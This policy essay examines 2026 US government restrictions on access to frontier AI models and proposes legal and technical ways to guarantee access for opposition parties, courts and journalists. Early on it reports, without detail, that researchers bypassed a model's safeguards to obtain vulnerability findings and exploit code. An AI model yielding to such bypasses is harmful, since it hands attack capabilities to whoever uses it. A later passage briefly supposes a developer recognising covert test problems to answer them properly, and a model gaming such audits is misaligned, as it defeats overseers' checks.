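On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to selected Glasswing partners. On 12 June the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both versions, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the directive, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

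Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. Its older models kept working. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates on which access changed:

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Everyone | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
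| 26 June | No customers | A set of US organisations, with government approval |
| 1 July | Everyone | US organisations, while Anthropic and the government discussed admitting others |

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called this the first known use of US export control powers of this kind.

The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The concern was reasonable because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a bypass that worked broadly could have given any user the hacking skills Anthropic was trying to withhold. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find such a bypass eventually.

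The evidence that Amazon had found one is weak. Anthropic reported that every other model it tried, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that he had reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specifics and officials described their evidence only verbally. The order also covered only foreign nationals, so even if Anthropic had been able to apply it as written, it would have done nothing about American criminals.

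A July opinion column in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, suggested that the administration might have been coercing a company it disliked. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a security risk after a dispute over military uses of AI, and Anthropic was suing. The dispute makes the suspicion reasonable, but nobody has produced evidence of the motive, and OpenAI, which had a better relationship with the administration, also faced a restriction two weeks later.

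Anthropic negotiated the return of Fable 5. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and accepted that the filter would also block harmless coding requests more often. It promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, provide staff and computing power to help test them, and share its reports on misuse before publishing them. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic made these commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

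Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, but the department had used its control over exports to much the same effect. Government researchers tested the new safeguards before the public regained access, so for part of June officials could work with Fable 5 while the opposition could not.

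### A request was enough for GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), so the evidence for it no longer depends on the unnamed source.

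It is less clear how much say officials had over the choice of partners. OpenAI wrote that their participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it gave officials a list of names. The Associated Press reported that the administration had to approve each customer, that it had approved about 20, and that OpenAI had named none of them. If a congressional committee had wanted to use Sol, the strongest version, to examine a defence contract that week, it would have had to be on an unpublished list that the executive branch had at least seen.

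OpenAI objected publicly, writing that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It still complied without a legal order. It had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight, which gave it a strong reason to agree. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that appointees in Washington were choosing who got the model, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

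### The partner list and the unpublished rules

On 17 July CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials had begun to decide which organisations could use new models. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, one of whom said the White House would approve partners through a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. The executive order had created the clearinghouse for a different job, coordinating the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

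A White House official, also unnamed, denied that the government gives approvals and told CNBC that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Quartz (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, also reported the story, but both relied on CNBC and so do not independently confirm it.

Some of this is on the record. The executive order gives the government a role in choosing partners, and OpenAI and Anthropic both described restricting their models at its request or order. Anthropic also said it was still coordinating with officials over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5. The claim that every future partner needs explicit approval still rests on anonymous sources. Such a requirement may make little difference in practice, since a company that has promised to cooperate is unlikely to admit a partner that officials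 object to.

The review framework has stayed private. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration finished it at the start of August and went through it with leading AI companies on the 4th, but had no plans to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework's requirements for the 30-day review include limits on which employees can use a model, secure storage, and detailed logs of who gets access. Those logs would help Congress only if it could see them.

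According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the government did not disclose which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are, or who the trusted partners are. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described partner status as one of the most sought-after designations in corporate America and reported that nobody outside the administration clearly understood how the programme worked.

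This secrecy favours large companies. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A start-up that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its next model will face a month's review, while a large competitor can plan its launch around one. Businesses on the partner list also get weeks or months with a model their competitors can't buy.

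### Britain loses its early look and gets it back

The restrictions also reached allies. AISI, the British testing institute, usually gets leading American models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers, but it did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, launched on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given the model to no organisation outside the United States.

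Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US testers had seen them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that an unnamed senior official explained that these were American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the wait was sometimes short or the policy was less uniform than he suggested. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

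On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls this a US reversal that, according to the Telegraph, Narayan had lobbied for. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, so it is uncertain how much access Britain regained. Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

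Forethought wants foreign governments among the holders of sensitive capabilities, which is attractive because a domestic ruler cannot appoint their judges or sack their officials. But Britain's experience shows that a ruler whose country hosts the suppliers can cut off a foreign government's AI without having any power over the government itself. An official of the United Arab Emirates told Axios in July (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026) that strategic partners should be part of the process, so that common standards would apply rather than something "that gets imposed".

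### Who hears from the testing centre

CAISI, the Commerce Department centre central to OpenAI's blueprint, is now poorly placed to inform anyone outside the executive branch. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

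Other facts in the report do not depend on those officials. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, argued that decisions with such public consequences "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

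A better-funded centre that reported only to the White House would test models more thoroughly, but the results would go to the president. If a legislature wanted to know whether a new model was unusually good at, say, finding legal loopholes, it would still have to ask the company or an evaluator whose access the company can limit.

Most recently, on 3 December, the White House met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and aimed to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The milestones cover how models behave, and none of them covers who gets to use the models.

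### Reasons and objections

The administration's broad case is stronger than its handling of Fable 5. Epoch AI's work on Mythos Preview supports the worry that such models make it much easier to build working attacks, and officials want time to secure American systems before anyone else gets the tools. The executive order also aims to protect American technology from theft by adversaries. New models were also arriving faster than the government could build a way to test them. OpenAI's preview, which officials requested while still writing their framework, filled that gap for GPT-5.6.

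Theft is a weaker reason to hold back a launch if rivals can build something similar. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks called this concerning. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he warns that restricting American models departs from the strategy Trump had announced a year earlier. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argues that the cut-off risked discouraging foreign governments and companies from relying on American AI in the long term.

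The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, objects on constitutional grounds. Its legislative counsel, John Coleman, told The National that developers and users of AI keep their First Amendment rights, including the right to share and receive information and to speak anonymously. He also complained that nobody knew which factors officials used to decide who gets access. The free-speech claim seems more persuasive for a reporter who wants help analysing a budget than for someone who wants a working exploit, but a ban on a whole model affects both.

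### Could officials shut out an opponent?

None of the reporting on these disputes describes an opposition party, court or newspaper that lost access because of its politics. The Fable 5 directive cut off every customer, and the GPT-5.6 restriction kept that model from nearly everyone. The closest case is Trump's February order against Anthropic, which targeted the company but also ended cheap access to Claude for Congress and the courts.

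A politically motivated refusal would be hard to detect. Suppose an opposition party asks for early access to a covered model and hears nothing for two months. The company may have doubted the party's security, officials may have objected, or nobody may have read the application. With no published criteria or list, the party could not tell which, and it would have little evidence to show a judge. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes decisions about who may use these models as moving from open politics into national security, where officials can more easily keep their reasons secret.

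The 2026 disputes therefore matter to the proposal mainly because they showed that the executive branch, one of the bodies that legislatures, courts and journalists would use AI to check, could restrict access to it. Within a single month, it stopped the use of one company's best models and narrowed the launch of another's. Competition did not prevent this, because officials could make the same request to each supplier. A president who wanted to slow down his opponents before an important vote could cite a security flaw and have a model withdrawn from everyone, while his own officials kept access for testing.

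Access returned fairly quickly in these cases. Fable 5 was back after 19 days, and Britain's testers regained access within weeks of the first reports. But Anthropic had early access, staff and computing power to offer in return, and Britain had ministers who could lobby Washington. An opposition party has nothing comparable to trade, and a legislature can pass an emergency bill in 19 days.

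## What would turn access into a guarantee

Anthropic could bargain with the government for the return of Fable 5, but a guarantee has to work for people who have nothing to bargain with. Access becomes a guarantee when neither the developer nor the ruling authority can withdraw it on its own.

A rule that only stops a government or a developer from cutting off access alone would leave a gap. It would have allowed OpenAI's restriction of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI acted together with the officials who asked for it. A body independent of both, in most countries a court, should therefore have to approve before a holder loses access. Developers will sometimes have a good reason to close an account, for instance if a political party's staff use it to defraud donors. A judge can hear such a case within days, with the party present to respond.

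Access can fail a holder in five ways:

- The company withdraws it.
- The executive orders the company to cut it off.
- The price, or a shortage of computing power, keeps the holder from using it.
- The holder quietly gets a weaker version.
- The provider or the state reads the holder's queries.

A party may never notice that its model is weaker or that someone is reading its queries.

### A duty to serve everyone alike

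A common carrier, such as a railway, has to serve anyone who pays its published price. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) proposes similar rules for AI models and the interfaces through which other businesses reach them. An AI company would publish its prices, accept all customers with limited exceptions, and treat outside customers as it treats its own products. Without the pricing rule, it could keep out an unwanted customer by quoting a price too high to pay. In some industries, regulators have also set the price.

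*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) turns the idea into a draft US statute. Its main example is Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software that relied on Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose access to some Claude models. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". OpenAI never completed the purchase. The draft would forbid unreasonable discrimination between similar customers in price, speed, reliability and the versions on offer. The same rule would protect a company in Windsurf's position and a newspaper that had annoyed its AI provider.

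The draft would not stop a company from withdrawing a model from everyone or refusing to sell it at all. A chief executive who uses an unreleased model is not a customer, so nobody could demand the same treatment.

The guarantee would be weakest against the executive, because companies would not have to serve anyone on a federal list of national security, intelligence or law enforcement risks. That exception makes sense for an arms smuggler, but a president could cut off the opposition just by having officials add it to a list. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring a judge's approval before a listing affects a domestic party, legislature, court or news organisation.

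Published prices would protect a small party from overcharging, but the party might still be unable to afford hundreds of agents at the ordinary rate. The draft also doesn't protect the privacy of queries.

Unequal quality is easier to forbid than to detect. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani (2026) suggest an audit that compares the service the company gives its own products with the service it gives similar outside customers, holding region, load and contract tier constant. It would flag differences of more than about 15 percent in delays or refused requests that last over a seven-day window without a documented reason. Auditors would not need private user data or the model's weights. But the audit would measure speed and reliability, so it could miss cases where outside customers get prompt but worse answers.

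Competition rules may also fail to cover the developer that matters most. A formal model with the same main title, *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), suggests neutrality duties for a company that meets four conditions: customers depend on it, it competes with those customers, it discriminates, and switching is costly. In its April 2026 assessment, Google and OpenAI met all four, while Anthropic's general consumer service met only the first, even though Anthropic had just announced Mythos Preview. A rule meant to check power should depend on how capable a company's models are, whatever its market share.

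Ramzanali and Rajan suggest the Federal Trade Commission or the Federal Communications Commission to enforce their statute, but don't settle on either. The president nominates the commissioners of both agencies, so the provision that could let state attorneys general and private parties sue matters most for an opposition party. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that such rules are hard to police, partly because customers may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. Besanson and Celani add that US courts are reluctant to force companies to do business with anyone, which is a reason to pass a statute instead of relying on antitrust suits.

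### What "right to compute" laws protect

A few American states have considered laws that sound like a guarantee of access. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows state and local governments to restrict the lawful private use of computing resources only if the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Its definition of computing resources covers software and machine learning. A newspaper in Helena that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would have a good argument against a state agency that told it to stop.

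The act's core provision, Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), is in a chapter on state actions that affect private property, and it protects people who already have the computers and the model. The act does not require any company to serve the newspaper. It also does not change federal law, so it would not have helped a Montanan who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

Other states have done less. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, Arizona's law only stops local governments from restricting computing at a person's home. LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2025) records that a proposed constitutional amendment in New Hampshire died in January 2026. Lawmakers there sent a later bill based on the same idea for further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

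### Contracts that cover every branch and party

Governments already buy AI, so they could make equal access a condition of their contracts. A company that wanted to sell a model to the president would have to offer the same model, on the same day and on the same terms, to the legislature, the courts and every recognised party. Forethought sees contracts as a promising way to spread influence between governments and AI companies because they are relatively easy to adopt.

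The cheap Claude deal for all three branches of the US government shows what to avoid. An executive agency had signed it, so the agency could end it for Congress and the courts as well. A better contract would work as follows:

1. A purchasing board with members from each branch and the main opposition party signs it.
2. The company promises every holder any version or feature that it gives to any executive office.
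3. Each holder can sue in its own name if the company breaks that promise.
4. Nobody can end the contract for a holder without the consent of the board, including its opposition members.

The company could still refuse to renew, or give up government business. The executive could not cancel the contract, but it could use export controls to block everyone's access to the model. Paying in advance for a fixed number of hours would solve the price problem until the holder used them up. A warranty against weaker versions would help only if someone tested for them. Even if the company promised not to read queries, it could still have the ability to read them.

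The holder would rely on the courts that hear contract disputes. Damages awarded two years later would do little for a party that lost its model the week before a vote, so the contract should entitle it to a rapid court order restoring access.

### Public models and public computing

If a public body trained and ran its own model, no company could withdraw it. Switzerland has gone further toward this than most countries. In September 2025 two federal technology institutes, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, which they had trained on a public supercomputer. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and anyone can download it, along with details of its training. It performed roughly as well as good open-weight models from a year earlier and far worse than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the month before. Apertus would be useful to a Swiss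 court that wants a model it can inspect, but a party that relied on it would be well behind a government that used a frontier model.

Other public efforts are also small compared with the industry. Taiwan had put more than $7 million into its own language model by early 2024, according to Brookings. Tan and colleagues say that public projects in Europe built separate models for separate languages and spread their computing power so thinly that none had enough for a frontier model. They argue that public funding should cover running models as well as training them.

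Public computers could instead run the best open-weight model that anyone has published, which would leave holders months behind the frontier. Something like this might come out of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which regulates developers' transparency and also created CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. A consortium is to report on what the cluster would cost, who would run it and who could use it, with a deadline of 1 January 2027 according to the text on Counsel Stack. But the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, said in May 2026 that the legislature had not yet provided any money, and that nobody can form the 14-member consortium until it does. CalCompute has therefore given no one access, and it shows how easily a legislature can weaken a public option by not funding it.

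Stanger's plan, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, would have libraries and other civic institutions run AI for their own communities, so that it has no single owner. She estimates that 100 to 150 of them could start for $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and that a full federal system would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five. The full system's annual cost, $10 billion to $15 billion, is about 2 percent of the roughly $700 billion that she expects the largest cloud companies to spend on infrastructure this year. A president would find such a system much harder to close than one federal agency. But Stanger would also cap the computing power of each library's AI and have it expire unless the community renews it. Those limits are sensible for a town archive, but a party preparing for an election needs access that doesn't expire.

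Public computing could also run short when demand is high. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) compares a public AI utility to an electricity grid and proposes pricing that would keep rich users from getting privileged access while others got degraded service. This helps with differences in ability to pay, but whoever runs the utility still decides who waits in a shortage. If a ministry runs it, the law should reserve a share of the computing capacity for the opposition, journalists and the courts.

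A public operator that publishes its model's weights cannot easily swap in a weaker model, though the original may be weak to begin with. The operator can read users' queries unless the system prevents it. People guaranteed access would depend on an independent board to protect them and on a legislature to keep funding the service. Narechania and Sitaraman note that the plan for a US national AI research resource left unclear how much the government would run its own computers and how much it would buy time from the big cloud companies. If it bought time, those companies could cut off its access.

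### Publishing the weights after a fixed delay

Lawmakers could let developers keep a new model closed for a fixed period and then require them to publish it. The developer would register the model when staff first used it, deposit a copy, and release the weights under an irrevocable licence when the period ended.

Once people had downloaded the weights, nobody could recall them. The executive could still ban their use, but it would have to search people's computers to enforce the ban. In Montana, a state agency would also have to justify the ban under the Right to Compute Act. Users could keep their queries on their own machines and check that they had the genuine model. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights right after training and keeping copies of it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so a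 downloader could recalculate it and compare it with the stored copies.

The delay has to be short to be useful. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four to six months on general measures, so a rule requiring release after a year would usually give people less than they could already download. The rule would matter most if companies stopped publishing strong models voluntarily. People would still need machines to run the weights, and models with dangerous hacking or biological skills would have to be exempt, for the reasons given in the discussion of misuse. A regulator would have to enforce the release date and be able to sue a developer that missed it.

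*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the US government itself needs open-weight models, because no vendor can withdraw them or interfere with how officials use them. This reasoning applies even more strongly to the government's opponents, who have less leverage over vendors. If officials get their own weights while everyone else still depends on vendors, access becomes less equal.

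### Several suppliers, some of them foreign

A party can do this without a new law by keeping accounts with three companies, at least one of them abroad, and storing its documents and instructions in a form that all three can use. Every few months it can move a real task from one company to another, to check that the process works before it has to switch.

This is a good defence against one company closing an account. The foreign account protects against the executive, because domestic suppliers can all receive the same government request, as American companies did in 2026. But the best foreign supplier may be well behind the frontier, and its home government can also cut access, as happened to Britain. The executive might also block the service or accuse the party of working for a foreign power.

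Comparing answers from three suppliers can show that one has suddenly become worse, but not that all three are giving the party less than they give the president. Keeping several accounts also costs more and lets more companies read the party's queries. Rules that made it easier to switch suppliers would help with the cost. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common interface across suppliers, which they compare to the rules that let people keep their phone number when they change phone companies. The party would depend on competition authorities for those rules, and on courts in more than one country to enforce its contracts.

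### A copy held by an independent custodian

Businesses that depend on a small software company sometimes pay a third party to keep a copy of its source code, which they receive if the company fails. A custodian could do the same with a frontier model. The developer would deposit the weights and the software needed to run them. If someone with guaranteed access lost it without a court's approval, the custodian would run the model for them on standby computers.

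An executive could try to seize the copy or intimidate the custodian. The custodian can make this harder by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among n institutions, so that any k of them can unlock the weights together. An attacker would then have to control k institutions to steal the model, or n − k + 1 to keep it locked. With five institutions and a threshold of three, either would require controlling three. If the threshold were two, a thief would need only two institutions, but a ruler who wanted to block the model's use would need four. Including a foreign court or university among the five would make capture harder still.

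The custodian protects against a developer that changes its mind, provided that it gets every new model. It can also compare its copy with what holders receive. It still needs money for standby computers, which would sit idle for most of the year. Its staff might be able to read queries, and thieves would have one more place to steal the weights from. A court would have to enforce the deposits and decide when the custodian may run the model.

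### How the forms compare

| Form | Company withdraws | Executive orders a cut | Price or computing power | Weaker version | Queries read | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve | Protects against singling out | Fails, given the exceptions | Equal prices only | Forbidden, hard to detect | Fails | Regulator, private lawsuits |
| Shared contracts | Protects until they expire | Partial, if the executive cannot cancel | Protects up to the prepaid hours | Partial, with testing | A promise only | Contract courts |
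| Public models and computing | Protects, if publicly run | Depends on who runs them | Partial, by rationing | Protects, but often far behind | Depends on who runs them | Independent board, legislature's budget |
| Delayed open weights | Protects after release | Mostly protects after release | Fails without machines | Protects, but months old | Protects on own machines | Regulator that enforces release |
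| Several suppliers | Protects | Partial, through foreign suppliers | Costs more | Partial, by comparison | More companies can read them | Courts in several countries, competition authorities |
| Custodian | Protects after deposit | Partial, with a divided key | Needs standby computers | Protects | Custodian might read them | Court that oversees it |

None of the six forms protects against all five failures, so a guarantee would have to combine them. Contracts and a duty to serve would cover everyday use. The custodian would matter in a crisis, and open weights would be the fallback if the custodian failed. Privacy would remain the weakest point, because most of the forms let somebody read what a party asks.

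Stanger wants operators to be able to prove what their machines are running without being able to read what users do on them, and cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute as a system that already works this way. For a frontier model, the developer would first give the custodian the fingerprint of the approved weights. The data centre's chip would then produce a signed record of the model and software it had loaded. The holder's computer would send its encrypted query only if this record matched the fingerprint. This addresses both of the failures that a holder cannot see. However, it requires trust in the chip's maker, and the record has to include any hidden instructions given to the model. Otherwise, the right weights with an instruction to be unhelpful would still pass the check.

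### A clause that could go into law

A legislature that wanted to combine these protections might start with a clause like this:

> A developer shall give every listed holder access to any frontier model within 60 days of its first internal use. The holder's permissions shall match the widest that the developer gives any of its executives or any public official, except for capabilities on the restricted list. The developer shall reserve 5 percent of the computing power it uses to run models internally and divide it equally among the holders. Holders may save unused hours for up to 30 days. Logs of a holder's use shall stay encrypted, and auditors may open them only with a court's approval. The custodian shall test, without notice, whether each holder receives the model it is entitled to.

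For capabilities on the restricted list, such as building hacking tools, the law could name a few trusted holders.

The allotment would be useful but far smaller than the developer's own share. If a developer ran 30,000 agents, the number that Anthropic reported in August, 5 percent would be 1,500 agents, or 100 for each of 15 holders. Each holder would get 2,400 agent-hours a day. A holder that used none for 30 days would have 72,000 hours saved, enough for 14 searches of the statute book at the 5,000 hours assumed earlier. The developer would keep 28,500 agents, 285 times as many as any one holder. A larger allotment would narrow the gap but cost the developer more, so the public should probably pay for the hours at cost.

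The substitution test also has limits. Suppose the true model solves 80 percent of a set of hard legal problems. The custodian sends similar problems through a holder's account, mixed in with ordinary work, and counts the correct answers. If p is the true model's success rate, q is the substitute's, and the custodian accepts a 5 percent chance of error in either direction, the number of problems it needs is about

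n = [1.645 × (√(p(1−p)) + √(q(1−q))) / (p − q)]²

The test would need about 200 problems to catch a substitute that solved 70 percent, 750 for one that solved 75 percent, and 4,500 for one that solved 78 percent. Catching a slight weakening therefore takes thousands of problems, which gives the developer more chances to recognise test problems and answer those properly. For this reason, the test works best alongside the signed record from the chip.

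#### A model that never turns 60 days old

The clause counts from a model's first internal use, so a developer could avoid it by changing models often. Suppose its staff start using version A on 1 March, replace it with a slightly better version B on 20 April, and replace that in early June. No version is in use for 60 days, so the company could claim it had no model to hand over, even though its staff had used excellent AI all spring. A company could also do this unintentionally, since it can retrain internal models continuously.

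Lawmakers could fix this by guaranteeing a level of capability in place of a particular model:

> On any date, each holder shall have a model at least as capable as the best one in internal use 60 days earlier.

The custodian would need dated copies to judge this, so the developer would have to deposit its best internal model every month, whatever the model was called. On 30 April, holders would be entitled to a model at least as good as version A, even if no one still used version A.

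#### Two months in which only the government has it

The clause would also let the government use a model before its opponents could. Under the June executive order, officials can get a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If they received it in the first week of internal use, they could have it more than seven weeks before the opposition without breaking the clause. That head start could matter a great deal when a government is rushing through an emergency law.

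A second sentence would close the gap:

> A holder's model shall also be at least as capable as the best one that any public official may use on that date.

Officials who test models for safety would need an exemption, or developers might stop showing them new models early. The exemption should cover only testing, and an auditor who answers to the legislature should be able to read the testers' logs. With these limits, a president's lawyers could use the model only when the opposition's lawyers could.

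### Who can repeal it

A ruling party with a majority could repeal the clause, and the ruling authority could then withdraw access alone. Adding the clause to the constitution could protect it, but most constitutions are hard to amend, and one that a ruler can amend easily would offer little protection. A simpler option is to keep any repeal from taking effect until after the next general election, as the US Constitution does with changes to the pay of members of Congress. Voters would get a say before the opposition lost its AI, though a ruler who cancelled elections could ignore that rule too.

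Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. Their parliaments could apply the clause only to companies that sell AI to their government, and a supplier that disliked the terms might leave a small market. Several small countries could buy together, so that a supplier that left would lose more revenue.

Parties are most likely to agree to any of this while none of them knows who will be in opposition after the next election. Forethought similarly argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support strong protections against coups if they imagine not knowing which position they will end up in. A government that is sure of staying in power has much less reason to accept the clause, even though its opponents would need it most.
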